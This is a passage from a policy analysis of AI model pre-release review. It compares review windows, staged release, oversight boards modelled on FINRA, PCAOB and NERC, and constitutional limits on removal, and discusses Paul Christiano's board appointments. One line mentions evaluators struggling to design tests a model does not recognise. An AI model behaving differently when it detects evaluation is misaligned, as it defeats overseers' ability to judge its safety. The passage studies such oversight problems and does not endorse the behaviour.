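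Amodei answers that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules say, and that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. This addresses the suspicion of capture better than the concern about China, since the frontier companies are the ones competing with Chinese developers. For China he relies on other measures, which Forkast describes as a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If the chip ban delayed Chinese developers by more than a month, the review would not help them catch up. Even with the tests, people outside the American market could still use untested Chinese models.

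Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that companies would face delays even without a compulsory review. It cites the restriction of Anthropic's models in June, which the administration lifted without explaining its decision, and says that "unpredictable and arbitrary regulatory responses will slow down innovation". A company can plan a launch around a known 30-day review much more easily than it can cope with an 18-day withdrawal without warning. But this argument works only if the compulsory review replaces such interventions, which would require a review law to limit the use of export controls.

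### Fixed windows, staged release and continuing review

With a fixed review window, the developer can schedule its launch and the evaluators know when their findings will matter most. This works well for tests of predictable length, such as running a model against a standard set of simulated networks. It works poorly for Apollo's problem, because nobody could tell in advance how long it would take to design a test that the model did not recognise.

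Staged release gains time by limiting who has the model instead of keeping it from everyone. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* points out that Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview nearly 60 days before Trump signed the June order. Officials therefore had about twice the order's 30 days to consider a model that the public still could not use, while selected defenders could use it to fix flaws. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by letting a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons postpone publishing its report, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report by the time of that deployment.

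Early customers also reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, though a few trusted companies are unlikely to use the model as criminals would. Early access can become valuable enough to fight over, as it did when the government approved the first users of GPT-5.6. Staged release also fails for an open model, because once any recipient publishes the weights, the later stages can no longer limit who has access.

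Continuing review is tied to the developer rather than to a model's launch. It can cover internal use and updates, and the evaluators already know the company's systems when a new model arrives. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's two texts take this approach. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the June draft of the House bill similarly, as private audits after training with no pre-market review. The weakness of this approach is that a dangerous model can appear between reports, and nobody has to reach a conclusion about it before its release.

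Reporting deadlines can narrow or widen that gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours after completing their assessment to report an imminent risk. An evaluator that discovered the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could lawfully wait more than five weeks to report it. The FRONTIER Act's rule is clearly better because its 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists.

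Giving evaluators continuing access and a short guaranteed window before release would avoid most of these problems. Suppose evaluators get a new model on June 1, when the developer's staff begin to use it widely. On July 10 the developer names the version it plans to release, and the evaluators have until July 24 to test that version and its final safeguards. They can extend the deadline once, to August 7, if they publish a reason. Once the window closes, the developer may release the model unless someone with the power to block the release does so.

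By July 24 the evaluators would have had the model in some form for 53 days, including 14 with the final version, and the developer would have waited only those 14 days after the model was ready. With 14-day final reviews, five developers releasing at Google's pace would have about six models in final review at once, or about 11 if every review needed the extension. The evaluators would also need staff working with each developer all year. That would cost more than an occasional 30-day test, but much of the work would be finished before the launch date created time pressure.

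## Who sits on the board and who can remove them

Most of the proposals contain little detail about who would decide, at the end of a review, whether to extend the deadline, publish a warning or allow a disputed model to be released. They contain almost nothing about who could dismiss those decision-makers.

| Proposal | Seats | Who appoints | Who can remove | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
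| White House voluntary review | No board; agency officials decide | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No board; a CAISI director under a Cabinet-level official | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for CAISI |
| Anthropic's framework | Not stated; legislators choose the agency | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators may have no financial interest in the developer; cooling-off periods suggested |
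| Anthropic's draft bill | No board; Commerce petitions and a federal judge decides | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluators certify themselves; their pay may not depend on the result |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Independent experts and open-source representatives; in an interview, also industry and government, with an independent majority | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | No board; one Under Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Not stated | Evaluators must show independence and disclose their funding; no special rule for the Under Secretary |
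| Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy | Some seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; total not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Rules for evaluators |
| Sunstein's commission | Five, with a chair | Not stated | Probably the president, at will | Not stated |
| SAFA; Australia's regulator | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The gaps matter less where government officials decide, because general federal law fills some of them. Federal officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects a company they own shares in or are negotiating a job with. Members of a private board have only the rules in its charter, so the gaps matter most in Hassabis's plan and in SAFA.

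The U.S. House of Representatives bill has no board and gives one person, the Commerce Secretary, a great deal of power. Expert panels may advise the Under Secretary on evaluators' licences. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but can ignore the advice, and can also choose the officer who hears the developer's objection. Anthropic's draft bill would instead let a single federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Federal judges serve for life, so they are the hardest of the decision-makers in the table for a president or a developer to punish.

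### Three boards that already exist

FINRA's by-laws allow 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. The board appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's list. Governors serve three-year terms and can serve at most two in a row. Two thirds of the board can remove a governor. The board can also end the term of a public governor who no longer qualifies, if keeping that person would upset the required balance between public and industry governors.

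The Securities Exchange Act requires only that at least one director represent investors and companies that issue securities. The public majority comes from the by-laws, which FINRA can't change without the SEC's approval. The definition of "public" is also fairly loose. Anyone who worked for a broker in the past year counts as industry, but someone who left 13 months ago can be a public governor if no material business tie remains.

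Congress created the **Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)** in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints its five full-time members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, at least five years must have passed since that person practised. Members may not take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension, and they may not practise before the board for a year after leaving.

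**The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).** NERC writes and enforces reliability rules for the power grid, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A 2005 law gives FERC authority over NERC similar to the SEC's authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, although Fortune described the SEC as the only federal agency with such explicit authority. Every trustee except NERC's chief executive must be independent, which rules out anyone who works for, or sits on the board of, a NERC member or any company with a direct financial interest in the board's decisions. Industry still has strong influence, because a committee of members' representatives elects the trustees to three-year terms and can decline to re-elect them. Companies also vote on draft standards before these reach the trustees.

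### How well the rules have worked

The PCAOB's rules kept practising accountants from controlling the board, but they did not make it consistently strict. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated that the PCAOB had fined the US arms of the four largest accounting firms a total of $6.5 million in 16 years. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in a single case about cheating on training exams. Congress had not changed the membership rules between those dates, but the SEC had dismissed the chair in 2021 and replaced most of the members. The cases differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that who appoints the members can matter more than how many seats each group has.

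From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to the SEC, the information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from a current one looking for a job there. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on exams. An AI overseer with secret tests would face the same danger, since an employee hoping to join a developer could give it the questions.

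NERC's trustees have shown that an independent board can overrule its industry. In 2024 companies voted down a draft rule on how solar and wind plants should behave during grid disturbances. FERC had set a November deadline, and in August the trustees used a special power for the first time to force the rule forward. NERC then filed it on time. Because the trustees acted under a regulator's deadline, the episode is weaker evidence of what they would have done on their own.

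FINRA does not publish how its governors vote, so it is hard to tell whether its public majority affects decisions. The FDA's advisory committees provide better evidence because their members vote in public on whether to support a drug. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15 years of these votes. Members with no financial ties voted for the drug about 52% of the time. Those with ties only to the company that made it voted for it about 63% of the time, and those who had served only on that company's advisory boards about 84%. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

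These figures don't prove that money changed votes, because a company may recruit experts who already like its products. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues also found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would not have changed which side won at any of the meetings it covered. Most of those votes were not close, but close votes would be much more common on a board that splits along industry lines.

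Hopes of a future job are harder to measure than payments, and the evidence on their influence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit rating analysts gave better ratings to companies they were about to join. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a reputation for skill also attracts employers. A member of an AI oversight board who wanted to work for a developer might likewise try to impress it with rigour, though this is less likely when the decision would delay its most important product.

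### One vote on an 11-seat board

Suppose the board of an AI standards body has six public members and five industry members. The body's testers find that a model's safeguards are weak, and the board votes on publishing a warning before launch. The public members vote for the warning and the industry members vote against it, so it passes 6–5. If one public member hopes to work for the developer and votes against the warning, it fails 5–6. An abstention would also defeat it, because a 5–5 tie is not a majority.

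The member has no offer and has started no negotiations, so there may be nothing to disclose and no rule broken. FINRA's power to end a term would not help either, because it depends on a member's actual ties. This is the "composition drift" that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned about in their Council on Foreign Relations article.

A narrow majority makes the problem likely as well as possible. If each public member has a 10% chance of being compromised at any given time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the six is compromised is:

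1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With eight public members and three industry members, three public members would have to switch for the warning to fail, and the chance of that is about 4%. With 11 public members, six would have to switch, and the chance falls to about 0.03%.

Those figures are based on the assumption that industry members always vote together and public members err independently. Rival developers may welcome a warning about a competitor's model, which would help this motion pass but could also let them use the board against whichever company has the fewest allies on it. Public members could also err together, for example if they all came from a few research groups that depend on the same donors. The larger public majority is still much safer, and it has little downside if industry experts can advise without voting.

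### Cooling-off periods, supermajorities and outside appointment

A cooling-off period weakens the link between a board member's vote and a later job with the company, because the company may not need that person two years later. One year is probably too short, since a member who expects to earn $2 million a year for a decade would still want the job after waiting a year.

The rule might also need a statute. California law voids most contracts that stop people from working in their profession, and several leading developers are based there. A private body like SAFA might therefore be unable to enforce a former board member's promise not to join one of those developers. It could bar members from owning shares in developers while they serve, which is easier to check than their career plans.

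Whether a supermajority rule helps or harms oversight depends on the default release rule. If a model must wait for approval, and approval needs eight of the 11 votes, the five industry members have to persuade three public members. If the developer may release unless the board objects, and an objection needs eight votes, four members can prevent one. Hassabis's voluntary stage lets developers release by default, so a supermajority rule would mostly protect them. Under either default, a minority can block any decision the rule covers, which could leave the board unable to update its tests.

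FINRA's board appoints its own public members, so a board that has drifted from its purpose can choose successors who think as it does. Neither rule addresses this weakness, but outside appointment does. If the SEC or another agency chose the public members, developers would have less influence, but the president would have more. Congress could divide the appointments so that no single appointer could fill a majority of seats. On an 11-seat board with eight public members, for example, the supervising agency could choose four, the National Academies two and a group of state attorneys general two. This arrangement might suit a private body, but if the body exercised federal power, the Constitution would limit who could appoint its members.

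A board can be independent of developers and still not be representative. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that any structure for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable, and objects that a handful of executives and officials now make the decisions in private. A board of distinguished computer scientists would meet only part of that demand. Publishing votes and the reasons for them would help with the rest, and would let outsiders check for the patterns that Pham-Kanter found at the FDA.

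### What the Constitution allows

The first legal obstacle is that the president must be able to control officials who exercise executive power. When the Supreme Court decided *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for cause. The Court held 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the PCAOB members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB in place. The SEC can now remove members at will, as it did with the chair in 2021.

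Later decisions have also weakened the outer layer of protection from removal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal. In June 2026 it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from the president's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Sunstein thinks the Court has now discarded the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others.

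If an AI body were built like the PCAOB, a president who disliked a finding could tell the SEC commissioners to replace the board, and could replace any commissioner who refused. Fixed terms would then depend more on custom than on legal protection. The president would at least have to act through several people, probably in public, whereas the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would answer to one Cabinet member.

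A private board avoids this problem, but courts let private organisations help regulate an industry only if a government agency supervises them and keeps the final say. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure, argued that FINRA was exercising government power without enough supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed on part of that claim, because expulsion could put it out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had the chance to review the case. It did not decide Alpine's broader argument that the president must be able to control FINRA's officials, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

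The ruling was preliminary and did not threaten FINRA's ordinary work, which the SEC supervises closely. The Supreme Court was also fairly permissive about private help in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates what carriers owe, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

Hassabis's compulsory stage would be more exposed to a challenge like Alpine's. If a private Standards Body failed a model, the developer could not sell it in the United States, and even a few months' delay could do lasting damage. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting the Standards Body recommend a block and giving a federal agency, say, ten days to confirm or reject it. But the president would control that agency, so an administration could have it reject the private board's decisions even if the board's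 members were safe from dismissal.

Most of these constitutional limits would not apply to SAFA, because it would exercise no government power. Its founders could give board members whatever protection from removal they liked, and could later withdraw it unless the charter prevented them.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board on September 9, 2026 shows how hard it is to define "independent". The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company and owns a large stake in it. Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board.

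He kept his government job as an adviser at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had "served" as a senior adviser there and was joining both boards as a director, but the Foundation's own announcement is a better source on both points. It describes him as a current adviser and adds in a footnote that he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

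Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation. The new director, Paul Christiano, is an unlikely choice for that purpose, given his record. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded a nonprofit that works to align AI with human interests. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

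Independence of mind is hard to write into a by-law, however, so boards use ties as a substitute. The three existing boards would treat Christiano differently if they applied their rules to AI developers:

- FINRA's rules would leave room for argument. His employment at OpenAI ended well over a year ago, and FINRA does not count a broker's independent directors as industry. The board would have to decide whether his seat at the Foundation was a material business relationship.
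- The PCAOB's rules would make him give up both roles, because its members work full time and may hold no other job.
- NERC's rules would exclude him while he remained at the Foundation, which has a direct financial interest in OpenAI.

NERC's test fits a frontier AI board best because it is easy to apply and does not require anyone to judge Christiano's character. However, it would exclude him, even though many people would trust him more than a stranger with no ties and little knowledge of AI.

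Christiano's recusal protects CAISI, but it keeps him out of evaluating models, which is CAISI's central task and the work for which the government most needs him. A promise to avoid only OpenAI's models would not have been enough, since a harsh finding about Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. SAFA's founders have reportedly considered him as science adviser, but on the same terms he could not advise on any model. There are few alternatives. The other reported candidate founded METR, which began as a project within Christiano's nonprofit.

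### Why a developer's own safety committee is not enough

Jordan News reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has final authority over the company's model releases, which is more power than most of the proposed outside bodies would have. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, noted that nobody knew whether it would use that power if profits conflicted with its mission. Sharma reports in *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* that a separate trust chooses members of Anthropic's board.

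The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would be useful because insiders can see a problem months before an outside evaluator does. But the committee would see only its own company's models. It would have no authority to set a standard for other companies, so if it delayed a release, a rival with a weaker committee could still go ahead. Its members would also serve a company that loses money when they block a release.

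An outside overseer can make such committees more effective by checking whether they have real authority. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit would examine whether a developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety framework. An auditor could ask, for instance, how often the committee has delayed a launch and whether executives have overruled it.
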